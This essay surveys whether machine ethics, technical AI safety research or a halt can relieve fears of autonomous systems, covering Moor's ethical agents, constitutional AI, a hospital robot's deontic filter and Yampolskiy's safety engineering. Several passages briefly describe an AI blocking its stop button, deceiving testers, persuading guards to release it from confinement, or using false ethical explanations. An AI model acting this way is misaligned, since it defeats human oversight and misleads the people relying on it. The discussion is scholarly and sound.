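# Are machine ethics and AI safety research enough to alleviate fears of autonomous intelligent systems?

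## The fears, the three answers to them, and what "enough" means

An autonomous intelligent system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, care robots and AI agents, which are programs that work towards a user's goal through many steps on a computer. Autonomy belongs to particular acts more than to whole machines. Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, a paper on why people treat machines as moral agents, describe the software that credit card companies use to catch thieves. When the program flags a strange purchase and an officer phones the customer, a person still makes the decision, but the program acts autonomously when it disables the card by itself.

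Many people fear autonomous intelligent systems, and there are three main answers to this fear. Machine ethics is research on making machines behave ethically. AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Halting means stopping or delaying the development or deployment of these systems.

People fear different things about autonomous intelligent systems, and a remedy for one fear may do nothing for another. A driverless car that behaves ethically, for example, still puts a taxi driver out of work. Whether machine ethics and AI safety research are enough, or only a halt would be, therefore depends on the fear. It also depends on whether "enough" means enough to make people calmer or enough to make it reasonable for them to be calm.

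### What people fear

Films have popularised the fear that a system will act on its own to harm people. In the academic version, the system need not be malicious. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise the usual argument. As systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions towards more distant goals, without supervision. Those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, for instance because accumulating resources helps with almost any goal. Proponents point to examples from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Sometimes designers reward the wrong thing, or the system learns a goal that matches the reward during training but diverges from it later.

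Bryson and Kime think people exaggerate this danger. They argue that people see language and reasoning as the essence of being human, so they identify with a machine that displays either one and assume it shares other human traits, such as the desire for power. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could beat most humans at chess, but its program had no representation of power or human society. This is a good argument against the ambitious robot of the films. It's weaker against the version without malice, and Bryson and Kime give a counterexample themselves. Internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves, have disabled computers around the world by hogging their processors, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers also wrote Deep Blue's program by hand, whereas developers today train their systems, and training can produce a goal that nobody wrote in.

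A separate fear is that people will misuse AI. Bryson and Kime see this as the real danger of AI, as it is of weapons, factories and political systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list cases that worry researchers, including bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and state surveillance. A system that does exactly what its user wants doesn't ease this fear, because the user may want to cause harm.

Some people object to a machine deciding who lives and who dies. Utku Köse's *Are We Safe Enough in the Future of Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2017 keynote published in 2018, describes the standard case of a driverless car in a crash that not everyone can survive, and adds an artificial doctor who must choose between several urgent patients. Better engineering might make such choices rarer, but someone still has to decide how the machine makes the rest. A person might find this frightening even if the machine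 chose as well as a surgeon would.

Köse also imagines a factory worker called Omega, an intelligent system so quick that the factory no longer lets humans in. He worries that losing work would harm people's income, social life and self-confidence. Bryson and Kime answer part of this worry by arguing that people value doing things more than the results, and that nobody wants a machine to fall in love on their behalf. That may console someone who fears becoming pointless, but it doesn't address the loss of income.

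The last fear is loss of human control. Köse asks whether every intelligent system should have a "red button" that stops it, and how to keep a system from blocking the button once it has learned what the button does. He also worries about intelligent systems that create or copy others faster than people can track them. A person can have this fear without expecting an attack, simply because nobody could step in if something went wrong.

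### Machine ethics, AI safety research and halting

Researchers in machine ethics either constrain a machine's choices or have it reason from moral principles. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives the field its best-known vocabulary. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine is one: it has to pay out the right sum, it checks that the money is there, and it often caps the day's withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's example is fictional, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. A normal adult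 human is the standard case. (Moor's fourth kind, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time would qualify.)

Moor thinks that full agents are too ambitious a goal for researchers for now, and that implicit agents are too modest a one. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, also concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A language model trained to refuse some requests outright and to weigh others probably falls between the two.

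An implicit agent is safe only in the situations its designer foresaw, so it does not reduce the fear of unforeseen ones. An explicit agent might cope with new situations, but only by making the moral judgement itself, which is what people who fear machines making life-and-death decisions object to.

AI safety research is harder to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm. They find that many people in the field use a narrower definition, which limits safety to catastrophic risks from future systems or treats it as a branch of safety engineering. The definition affects which fears the research can address, because a field that studies only future catastrophes can't help someone who expects to lose her job next year.

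The broad definition, however, covers research on how to govern AI, so a study of how best to ban a dangerous system could count as AI safety research. It would then make little sense to ask whether safety research is enough without a halt. For this question, the term has to cover only technical work.

Technical work already takes many forms. Evaluators test whether a model can produce dangerous output, and red teams attack it as malicious users would. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Developers remove hateful or dangerous material from the training data and train models further on human judgements of their answers. Others work on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who couldn't have assessed the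 answer alone judges who won. Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also report that many researchers doubt that watching how a model behaves can ever give strong enough guarantees, because a model could deceive the people testing it.

Machine ethics and AI safety research overlap. Köse sees no firm border between them. The writer who introduced an issue of the magazine Philosophy Now on moral machines expected the subject, for the foreseeable future, to be mainly about making autonomous systems safe and having their actions reflect human values. But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has called machine ethics the wrong approach and safety engineering the right one.

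Halting can mean a temporary pause, a permanent ban or a slower pace of development. It is very appealing because it doesn't depend on anyone designing the machine correctly, but it gives up whatever good the machine would have done. Bryson and Kime illustrate this trade-off with cars, noting that a complete ban would solve the problem of road deaths, but people keep buying cars because each owner decides that the convenience is worth it.

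### Anxiety as a reason for research

In his paper, Köse says that anxiety about AI at least partly gave rise to both machine ethics and AI safety research, and that this anxiety seems to be growing. He then offers about a dozen suggestions for building "good" intelligent systems.

He proposes a global "tree of priorities", a hierarchy for settling conflicts between humans, other living things and intelligent systems. "Appropriate authorities", whom he doesn't identify, would be in charge of it. He wants more research on Moor's implicit and explicit ethical agents, and on interruptible agents, which people could stop with the red button. He would classify systems by danger level and confine the dangerous ones to particular tasks and fields. He also suggests that humans keep some tasks for themselves, which is effectively a small halt.

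Köse proposes Asimov's three laws as the starting point for a set of rules. A robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey humans unless that breaks the law against harm. It must protect itself unless that breaks either of the other laws. Köse considers the laws strong enough to cover the whole logic of an ethical and safe system, but Moor had already explained why they aren't. A robot that took the ban on inaction literally might have to leave its owner and roam the world preventing harm. A robot assistant might block many of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk.

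The rest of the list is more vague than wrong, and much of it is reasonable. But Köse didn't measure anyone's anxiety. He ran no survey or experiment, and didn't compare how people felt before and after hearing about a remedy. He assumes that anxiety is widespread and growing, and never tries to show that his remedies would reduce it. They might make AI safer without making anxious people any less anxious.

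### What would count as relief

To find out, a researcher would first have to decide what to measure. Fear is an unpleasant emotional response to a perceived danger. Psychologists often reserve the word for a present threat and use "anxiety" for the anticipation of a future one, so much of what people call fear of AI is, strictly speaking, anxiety. Surveys more often ask about worry or concern, which are milder and more reflective. A person can tell a pollster she is very concerned about AI without being distressed by it.

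Aversion means rating an act as less acceptable when a machine does it than when a person does, and it can exist without fear. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what someone eats for her next meal, but she would still justifiably prefer to decide for herself. Making the robot safer won't change her mind, because she isn't objecting to danger.

Trust is also different from the absence of fear. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi et al. (2020) define a user as trusting an AI system when she believes it will keep to some contract, meaning a behaviour she expects of it, and accepts being vulnerable if it doesn't. She distrusts it when she believes it may act against her interests. Someone who has never thought about the matter does neither. Trust also requires the user to see a risk. A loan officer who relies on an AI credit score trusts it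 only if she understands that the score could be wrong and that a wrong score could cost money. So a user can trust a system and still have some fear of it, while someone who sees no danger may feel that way because she isn't paying attention.

Trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the system will behave as expected. Jacovi and Miller point out that even a trustworthy system can attract unwarranted trust. Suppose a patient trusts a reliable care robot because it has a kind voice. Her trust is unwarranted because she would also have trusted a dangerous robot with the same voice.

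Fear can fall in three ways: the danger shrinks, people come to believe it has shrunk, or someone withdraws the feared thing. Schneier (2008) explains in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, an essay on security in general, that the danger and people's beliefs about it need not change together. He describes two ways to make people feel more secure. One is to make them more secure and hope they notice. The other is to make them feel more secure without changing the facts and hope they don't notice.

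Public feeling can then follow the facts only if people notice them. Schneier thinks they do when they have enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion from and emotion doesn't cloud the issue too much. If someone sells a useless burglar alarm, crime figures will soon show that it doesn't work. If someone sells a national defence against terrorism and there are no attacks before or after it, nobody can tell whether it worked. Similarly, driverless cars produce crash records, so public feeling about them could follow the facts in time. But a loss of control over a very capable AI system might happen once or never, and a long period without one would look the same whether the safeguards were excellent or worthless.

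Withdrawal works more directly. If a city bans driverless cars, its residents no longer have to fear them on its streets. But a pause only delays the systems, and a slowdown doesn't withdraw them at all. Even if one country bans them, its citizens can still fear what other countries build.

An answer to fear is therefore enough only if it reduces fear and the reduction is warranted. Fear is warranted when it's in proportion to the danger that the available evidence supports, so a reduction is warranted when it brings fear closer to that level. Usually this means that the danger has shrunk, but it can also mean that the fear was too great to begin with. If Bryson and Kime are right about robot conquest, someone who reads them and calms down has good reason to, although no machine has changed. A measure can meet only one of the two conditions, either by reducing fear when that isn't warranted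 or by leaving fear unchanged when a reduction would be warranted.

| | A fall in fear is, or would be, warranted | A fall in fear is not, or would not be, warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear falls** | Driverless cars crash less often, and people see the figures | A company puts an "ethical AI" label on an unchanged system, and people believe it |
| **Fear does not fall** | Engineers build a stop button that works, and nobody outside the laboratory hears of it | A safety measure fails, and everyone knows that it failed |

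The false label is the worst case because it encourages people to rely on a system they ought to avoid. The unknown stop button is well worth having, even though it relieves no one's fears. Schneier also warns that politicians and companies manipulate the feeling of security for their own gain, whether by stirring up fear or by offering comfort.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different tests. Philosophical argument can show that a fear is confused or that a remedy can't work even in principle, but it doesn't show how people feel. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of a single measure on fear or aversion, though the machine is often imaginary. Evaluations of AI systems provide evidence about the danger, and therefore about whether a fall in fear would be warranted. Deployment and incidents bear on both tests because the public can see whether real machines cause harm, though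 many other things change at the same time. Surveys record how many people worry and what about, and surveys of experts also provide some information about the danger, to the extent that the experts' judgement is sound. Past halts of a technology are evidence of whether a halt can last and, where someone asked, whether people felt safer afterwards.

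## How ethics is built into a machine, and why good conduct does not by itself earn trust

Engineers can try to build ethics into a machine by giving it explicit rules, having it learn from examples of human judgement, or training a language model on written principles. These methods aim to improve the machine's behaviour, but they do not automatically give a bystander a reason to trust it, because a well-designed machine can do something that looks terrible and a badly designed one can behave well by chance.

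Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed the field and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, counting detailed designs as well as working systems. The field's usual classification, from 2005, divides designs into top-down ones that start from a moral theory, bottom-up ones that learn from data, and hybrids that do some of both.

### Rules, examples and written principles

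To build ethics in by rule, people first decide what the machine should do, and engineers then turn the answer into conditions the machine can check. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video, and offers them insulin when the level reaches a threshold. The inference is hard, but the ethical part is trivial because people have already decided when to offer insulin. This is moral compliance, in which the machine applies a moral rule without deciding a moral question itself. With a broader principle, such as "protect the patient's health and respect her wishes", the machine has to work out what the principle requires in a particular ward and what to do when the patient's health and wishes conflict.

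Anyone can read explicit rules, but somebody has to think of them all. In *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, Speith (2023) wants carefully chosen principles to guide machines. He expects that any non-trivial system will need too many for people to write by hand, and suggests that machine learning could supply them. People also disagree about which moral theory the rules should follow, so Speith proposes choosing principles that are acceptable under most theories, even if for different reasons. It can also be hard to tell which theory a machine follows. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers in the survey by moral theory, and after several rounds they still couldn't agree on four.

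Designers can have a machine learn an ethical rule from examples instead of writing the rule themselves. Cave and colleagues describe a healthcare robot, designed by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, that has to balance a duty to protect a patient's health against a duty to respect her autonomy. Suppose ethicists agree that the robot should accept a patient's refusal of a painkiller but should alert a nurse when a diabetic patient refuses insulin. The designers collect cases like these, each with the ethicists' answer. A learning program then searches for a rule that fits all of them, perhaps one that compares the harm of a missed dose with the seriousness of overriding a refusal. The robot applies that rule to new patients.

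The rule can only be as good as the cases it is learned from. If the ethicists shared a blind spot, the robot will learn it, and where they disagreed, there is no right answer for it to learn. The program may also find a rule that fits every example for the wrong reason and fails on the next patient.

Language models need another approach, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers write principles in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its version, "constitutional AI", in 2022. In the first stage, the model drafts an answer to a request, often one chosen because it invites a harmful reply. The developers have the model criticise the draft against one of the principles and rewrite it, then train the model further on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to the same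 request, and an AI system picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices to train a separate scoring program, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards answers that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because an AI system makes the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make.

Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. The January 2026 version contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains values and the reasons for them, in the hope that the model will use good judgement in cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, also contains fixed prohibitions. It ranks instructions by their source, so a developer's instructions outrank a user's.

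This method is a hybrid of written rules and learning. People can read the principles, but the model acquires its behaviour through training, which doesn't add a step that checks each answer against the document. A model could therefore describe its constitution perfectly and still break it, and only tests can show how often it does.

### A robot in a hospital

Explicit rules are the easiest of these methods to inspect, so they are the best case for the idea that good conduct earns trust. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, apply them to a small imaginary hospital where a care robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Travelling uses up the robot's battery, and once it starts to recharge it doesn't stop until the battery is full. Patients can request anything from a glass of water to resuscitation.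 Requests don't show how urgent they are, because patients might be tempted to mark everything as urgent. The robot has to choose between answering a request and recharging, with only the probability of each kind of task to indicate what the patient needs.

Suppose first that the robot has no ethics and simply maximises expected utility, the standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. The designer gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for better outcomes. For each action, the robot multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

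EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action, what the robot knows) × U(outcome)

The robot then takes the action with the highest total. A designer who cares about patients can make the reward for saving a life larger than the penalty for a flat battery, so the robot will drain its battery to save someone.

Baum and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate her, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely later. To illustrate with numbers that aren't from Baum and colleagues, say that a resuscitation is worth 100, and that a recharged robot would on average perform 1.5 later resuscitations that a stranded robot would miss. Staying is then worth at most 100 and leaving is worth 150, so the robot leaves. Raising the value of a resuscitation to 1,000 doesn't change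 the decision, because leaving is then worth 1,500. The designer could add a penalty for abandoning a patient, but a large enough number of likely emergencies would outweigh any finite penalty.

Someone who only counts lives would say it isn't wrong for the robot to leave, because leaving saves more people on average. Baum and colleagues reply that at least some ethicists would disagree. They add that even an ethicist who approved of leaving would probably not want anyone to build such a robot, because people who saw it walk away from a dying patient wouldn't trust it. This prediction is plausible, though they offer no experiment to support it. The constraint would then serve partly to reassure people, and the hospital might accept saving fewer lives on average in return for a robot that patients will allow near them.

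Their remedy is a deontic filter, a step that removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses the most useful one that remains. ("Deontic" means concerning duty.) Each principle in the filter has the form "if the world is like this, only these actions are permissible". The principles have ranks, and the highest-ranked principle that applies decides the matter. If several of the same rank apply, an action has to satisfy all of them. The hospital robot's filter comes down to this:

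- If the request is urgent, the robot must answer it.
- If the request is trivial and the battery wouldn't last for the task and the trip back to the charging station, the robot must recharge.
- In all other cases it may do either.

When a patient needs resuscitation, the filter permits only staying, so the robot stays and never counts the 150 in favour of leaving. It compares expected utility only when the filter permits both actions, and picks one at random if they are equally useful.

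The filter is attractive because it gives a guarantee. One drawback is that principles of equal rank can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. Baum and colleagues say designers should avoid such sets of principles if the robot must never stop working, and they don't try to settle what it should do in a true dilemma.

### When the robot doesn't know how urgent the request is

The guarantee also requires the filter to have a definite answer on whether the request is urgent, but the robot has only a probability that it is. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the strict filter with a method that weighs reasons.

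For every situation consistent with its information, the robot finds the principles that would apply and the actions they would permit. Each principle counts as a reason for the actions it permits, and the strength of that reason is the probability of the situation multiplied by the weight of the principle. The robot adds up the reasons for each action, adds the action's expected utility, and takes the action with the highest total.

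Suppose the battery is too low to answer the request and get back, and there's a 0.3 chance that the request is urgent. Suppose also that the principle for urgent requests has a weight of 10 and the one for trivial requests a weight of 3. These numbers are again illustrative and don't come from Baum and colleagues.

| Possible situation | Probability | Weight of the principle | Action it supports | Strength of the reason |
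|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is urgent | 0.3 | 10 | Answer | 3.0 |
| The request is trivial | 0.7 | 3 | Recharge | 2.1 |

If the two actions have the same expected utility, the robot answers the request, by 3.0 to 2.1. But in 70% of such cases the request is trivial. The robot uses the last of its battery to fetch a glass of water and then sits in the corridor, unable to help anyone. An observer who knows its rules can see that it has broken one of them. But nothing has malfunctioned, and a sensible nurse with the same information might have done the same.

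The opposite mistake is worse. If the chance of an urgent request is only 0.2, the reason to answer has a strength of 2.0 and the reason to recharge has a strength of 2.4, so the robot recharges. In one out of five such cases, it leaves someone who urgently needs help. With these weights, the robot switches to answering when the chance of an urgent request rises above 3 in 13, or about 23%. Expected utility can also change the decision. In the original example, the robot would recharge if that were more useful than answering by more than 0.9. The filter absolutely forbade leaving a dying patient, but now other considerations can outweigh that rule.

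Baum and colleagues admit that nobody could verify that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there's the slightest hope, and that their system may not be "verifiably" ethical although its behaviour is always justifiable. For more dangerous machines, such as autonomous weapons, they would let the filter override everything else, even if the machine sometimes stopped working. That seems right for weapons, but it's odd to class a robot that resuscitates people as less dangerous.

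The robot's choice also depends heavily on how it combines its scores. Baum and colleagues compare an option that scores 18 for moral reasons and 3 for usefulness with one that scores 10 for each. Adding the scores favours the first option, by 21 to 20, but multiplying them would favour the second, by 100 to 54. They choose addition because they think of reasons as forces that push and pull, but say this choice isn't final. Addition also requires moral reasons and usefulness to share a scale, and the framework includes no method for setting it. They also assume that the robot has sound probabilities, for instance from past records. They leave aside situations where the odds are unknown, which are the ones that worry people who fear the unforeseen.

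### Do people need an explanation before they can trust the machine?

A year earlier, in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) used the same robot to argue that even verified moral behaviour isn't enough to justify trust in a machine, which must also be able to explain its decisions.

The argument is that the robot has to guess how urgent a request is from limited information, so it will sometimes do the wrong thing even if its principles are good and it applies them correctly. An observer sees only what the robot does. If its battery runs out while it is fetching water, she can't tell whether it weighed the odds sensibly, has a faulty sensor or follows bad principles. Until she can, she has no good reason to keep relying on it. An explanation that included the 30% chance, the two principles and their weights would let her tell.

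In a more dramatic example from Speith, a robot in an intensive care unit turns away from a patient who is about to die. Onlookers who know it is supposed to be capable of moral reasoning begin to doubt that it is. The robot explains that it knew the patient was in a critical condition, but estimated that its battery wouldn't last, so it went to call a doctor. Speith says that if the onlookers think this made sense, they should stop questioning the robot's moral capacities.

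This is a good argument about the onlookers, but it doesn't show that trust always needs explanations. Warranted trust needs good evidence, which a track record can also provide. A hospital could log the robot's requests for a year, check whether about 30% of the requests like this one were urgent, and compare patients' survival with and without the robot. A manager who saw good results could reasonably trust the robot even if it had never explained anything. The patient's daughter in the corridor doesn't have those records, so an explanation would help her more.

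Cave and colleagues suggest when a system's track record is not enough to justify trusting it. If a system only recommends patients for a particular cancer treatment, the hospital can check whether fewer people die or fall ill from untreated tumours and from unnecessary treatment. If so, the hospital has a reason to trust the system even if it can't explain itself. But a system that manages every treatment decision in the hospital has to decide which groups of patients come first. People can't tell from survival figures whether it chose rightly, so they would need to know its reasons. The argument for explanations is therefore strongest where people disagree about what a good result is, which includes many of the life-and-death choices they fear leaving to machines.

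An explanation helps only if it's true. People often justify a decision with reasons they thought of afterwards, and a machine's explanation can also be a rationalisation. Baum and colleagues avoid this problem in their own robot by explaining each decision with the same record of arguments that produced it. The explanation can still contain a bad estimate or a badly chosen weight, but an observer can look for such errors in the record.

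Many machines don't make decisions this way. In a footnote, Baum and colleagues consider a robot whose decisions come from machine learning that nobody can follow. Someone could reconstruct its arguments afterwards, perhaps from the outside, but they concede that the reconstruction might be a rationalisation that doesn't reflect the robot's true reasons. They leave this to future research, but suggest that researchers might use such explanations to predict what the machine will do and then try to prove the predictions wrong.

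This test is sensible, but it is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. Suppose a robot explains its decisions by the weights 10 and 3, and the two actions are equally useful. It should start recharging when the chance of an urgent request falls below 23%. If it still answers requests at 10%, the explanation is false. A robot that passes, however, might still be working in some other way that gives the same results in the cases tried.

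The problem in the footnote is normal for language models. The same network produces both a model's answer and its explanation of that answer, and developers have trained that network to produce text that fits their principles. The model would therefore tend to cite those principles whether or not they influenced the answer.

Cave and colleagues call explanations that don't reflect the actual reasoning "just-so" stories. They also warn that a malicious machine that is good at ethical explanation could persuade people to accept conduct they should reject. That would reduce fear as a false "ethical AI" label does, and probably more effectively, because the machine could answer questions.

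A true explanation may increase fear. Speith points out that people will be less willing to accept a machine if its explanation reveals principles they reject. He rightly doesn't count this as a disadvantage, because the aim is acceptance that fits the facts. But it means a hospital can't rely on explanations to calm people. A woman who learns that her father waited for help because his request had only a 20% chance of being urgent may trust the robot less, perhaps with good reason.

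### The risks of a machine that reasons about ethics

Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but only if people can manage four kinds of risk. One is that the machine fails or someone corrupts it. A robot with excellent principles will still do harm if it fails to notice a person in the room. Small errors also matter more in machines than in people, because a large carmaker can put the same error into every car it sells. The capacity for ethical reasoning may also be easy to corrupt. A robot that can work out what would protect a patient already knows much of what it would need to hurt her, so an attacker may not have to change much.

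Another risk is that a few programmers impose their values on everyone else. Some philosophers believe that moral values can't all be reduced to a single one. If they're right, there is only a partial ordering of actions, which means that for some pairs neither action is better and they aren't equally good either. A machine facing such a pair still has to act, and the tie-breaker its programmers choose will apply wherever people use the machine, including in cultures that would have chosen differently. The weights of 10 and 3 in the hospital would be a small example of this.

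Cave and colleagues also worry about creating moral patients, beings whose interests people have a duty to respect. The capacities that make a machine a moral agent might also give it a claim not to be switched off, which would make it harder to justify a stop button as a safeguard. In 2018 they thought it unlikely that machines could yet feel pleasure or pain, but they noted that some philosophers base moral status on other capacities, such as self-awareness.

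The last risk is that people lose their own moral judgement. If a robot always decides when to overrule a patient who refuses her medicine, nurses may never learn to make that decision, or may forget how. The robot will then tend to need help in the strangest and hardest cases, possibly at very short notice, from people who are out of practice. Cave and colleagues describe an extreme version in which machines do so well that people hand over decisions too complex for any human to follow, and eventually no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail. Machines that behaved well could therefore bring about a form of the loss of control that people fear, perhaps without anyone being afraid while it happened.

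In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) answers these worries by arguing that machine ethics should only try to make machines behave more as people morally want them to, even if just slightly. A machine that follows principles doesn't need free will or consciousness, so there's little danger of creating a moral patient by accident. This reply works well for that risk but does less about the others, since attackers can corrupt a simple rule-follower too, and people can come to depend on it. Speith thinks explanations would help here by exposing faults and letting people make an informed final decision.

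He also argues that people will deploy more and more machines whatever happens, and that a slightly moral machine is better than one with no morals. This is true if people will deploy the machines anyway.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

An artificial moral agent here means a machine that reasons about moral questions without human input at the time. Some machine ethicists have presented such machines as an answer to public fears. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited a standard collection on machine ethics, acknowledged fears about robots and suggested that machine ethics might be a more realistic solution than preventing robots from being developed.

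In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject this suggestion, among others. They note that it assumes giving robots moral competence will put the public at ease. They conclude that commercial development of artificial moral agents, the products of machine ethics, should stop until machine ethicists give good reasons for it.

They argue in part that nobody has to give machines moral roles. A machine can work in a place where lives are at stake while people make the moral decisions. Corti, for example, is an AI system that analyzes a caller's speech and breathing during an emergency call to estimate the risk of a heart attack. It passes the estimate to the operator, who decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a nursing home could hurt someone, so people train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

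Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say the same about preventing harm. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Stopping robots from hurting people is a matter of safety, and calling a robot "moral" only encourages people to believe that it cares about them. They also reject the argument that complex machines need ethics because nobody can predict what they'll do. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this harms no one because it can only play Go. People can restrict where they use unpredictable machines.

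They are convincing on whether moral machines are inevitable. But restricting machines has drawbacks, which are greater for some machines than for others. Corti can give its estimate to an operator, but a driverless car in a crash may have only a fraction of a second to respond, so the only way to keep it from having to make moral decisions may be to keep it off the road.

According to Cave and colleagues, a capacity for ethical reasoning is useful only when nobody can write a complete rule in advance and the machine may face an open-ended variety of situations. An automated factory that must shut down whenever a person walks in may have trouble detecting people, but shutting down when it does requires no ethical reasoning. By this standard, a cash machine doesn't need the capacity either, but a robot that has to decide when to override a patient's refusal might. People who don't want machines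 to reason about ethics can keep them out of jobs like the robot's, which would restrict far less than stopping autonomous machines altogether.

Part of the dispute is about how to define "artificial moral agent". In a joint response, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) include implicit agents in Moor's sense, which would cover a cash machine with a withdrawal limit. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't object to safety features, only to moral reasoning that goes beyond safety. Baum and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They want to constrain machines with moral principles but don't think the field should aim at true ethical decision-making for now.

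The disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition. Other philosophers have replied that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that keeping a machine from acting is also a choice with moral consequences. If driverless cars would prevent many accidents, banning them because people disagree about crash ethics means accepting those accidents. The strength of this argument depends on how many accidents the cars would prevent, and it is weaker for a robot that does what a nurse could do.

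John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim take the opposite view from van Wynsberghe and Robbins and claim that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. If so, people should want machines to have more autonomy. In the Kantian tradition they draw on, being autonomous means acting for reasons, and an agent that acts for a reason must accept that the same reason would justify the same act by anyone else in the same position. A machine that lied whenever it was convenient would have to accept that everyone may lie when it's convenient, but then nobody would believe the lie. The machine's reason would be self-defeating, so it wouldn't really be a reason, and the machine wouldn't be acting autonomously.

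This argument assumes that ethics follows from consistent reasoning, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that engineers could build a machine that acts only on such reasons and could tell when they had succeeded. Above all, it uses "autonomous" in a special sense. In the ordinary sense, a machine can be autonomous and still act for bad reasons or for none. Hooker and Kim would say that such a machine isn't truly autonomous, but people would have just as much reason to fear it.

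## Arguments for safety engineering or a halt instead

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objects to the aim of machine ethics, so better methods wouldn't satisfy him. His argument, from *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about ethics, so no moral code for machines could satisfy humanity as a whole.
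2. A machine that handled moral questions as well as a person would still sometimes act immorally, because people do, and nobody should accept that from a machine they designed.
3. If people hand moral decisions to machines, they won't be able to take the power back.
4. Engineers should therefore build machines that are safe and law-abiding, and that can prove it, instead of machines that debate right and wrong.

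In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yampolskiy added that nobody could punish a machine for a bad decision, and compared it to an immortal dictator who is immune from prosecution. A safety engineer, by contrast, treats an AI system as a product and asks whether it follows its specification. In one of his examples, a fully autonomous military drone has to decide which people are enemies worth killing, but a drone that finds possible targets and waits for a person's order does not.

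The first premise is true, but people who disagree about ethics still live under shared laws. Yampolskiy relies on this when he asks for law-abiding machines. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a mutually acceptable law matters more than agreement on values. But laws differ between countries, and legislators write them partly from moral convictions. Asking machines to obey the law therefore moves the moral disagreement from engineers to legislators. That's an improvement, because legislatures have procedures for settling disagreements, but the machines' behavior would still depend on moral judgments.

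Whether the second premise holds depends on what the machine does. Occasional mistakes are a poor reason to reject a care robot that makes fewer bad decisions than the nurses it works with. But making mistakes less often than a person is not enough when a single mistake could kill everyone. The third premise also applies best to very powerful systems, since a hospital can unplug a care robot.

Yampolskiy mainly criticizes attempts to build what Moor calls a full ethical agent, but most machine ethicists are trying to build something more modest. The deontic filter in Baum and colleagues' hospital robot, for example, is closer to a product specification than to an artificial ethicist.

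### A machine that can prove it is safe

Yampolskiy and Fox develop the alternative in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability across many kinds of task.

One measure is to confine the system and ask it only "safe questions", whose answers people could check for themselves. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and doesn't know which is more promising. She asks the AI which to try first. It can answer with a single bit, which leaves it little room to hide a message. If the answer is wrong, the cure arrives three years later, which might also have happened if she had chosen without the AI. Yampolskiy and Fox consider confinement a stopgap, because a system cleverer than its guards might persuade them to release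 it.

Yampolskiy and Fox also reject rules or law as a way to control such a system. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and want the benefits of cooperation. A system far more powerful than any state could evade the punishment and do without the benefits. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that the system must have the goal of benefiting people, and must keep that goal as it redesigns itself.

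Some advocates of safety engineering would ideally have every generation of a self-improving system produce a proof of its safety that outsiders could check, because small risks accumulate over many generations. As an illustration, if each of 1,000 rounds of self-improvement had an independent 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe successor, the chance of at least one unsafe successor would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

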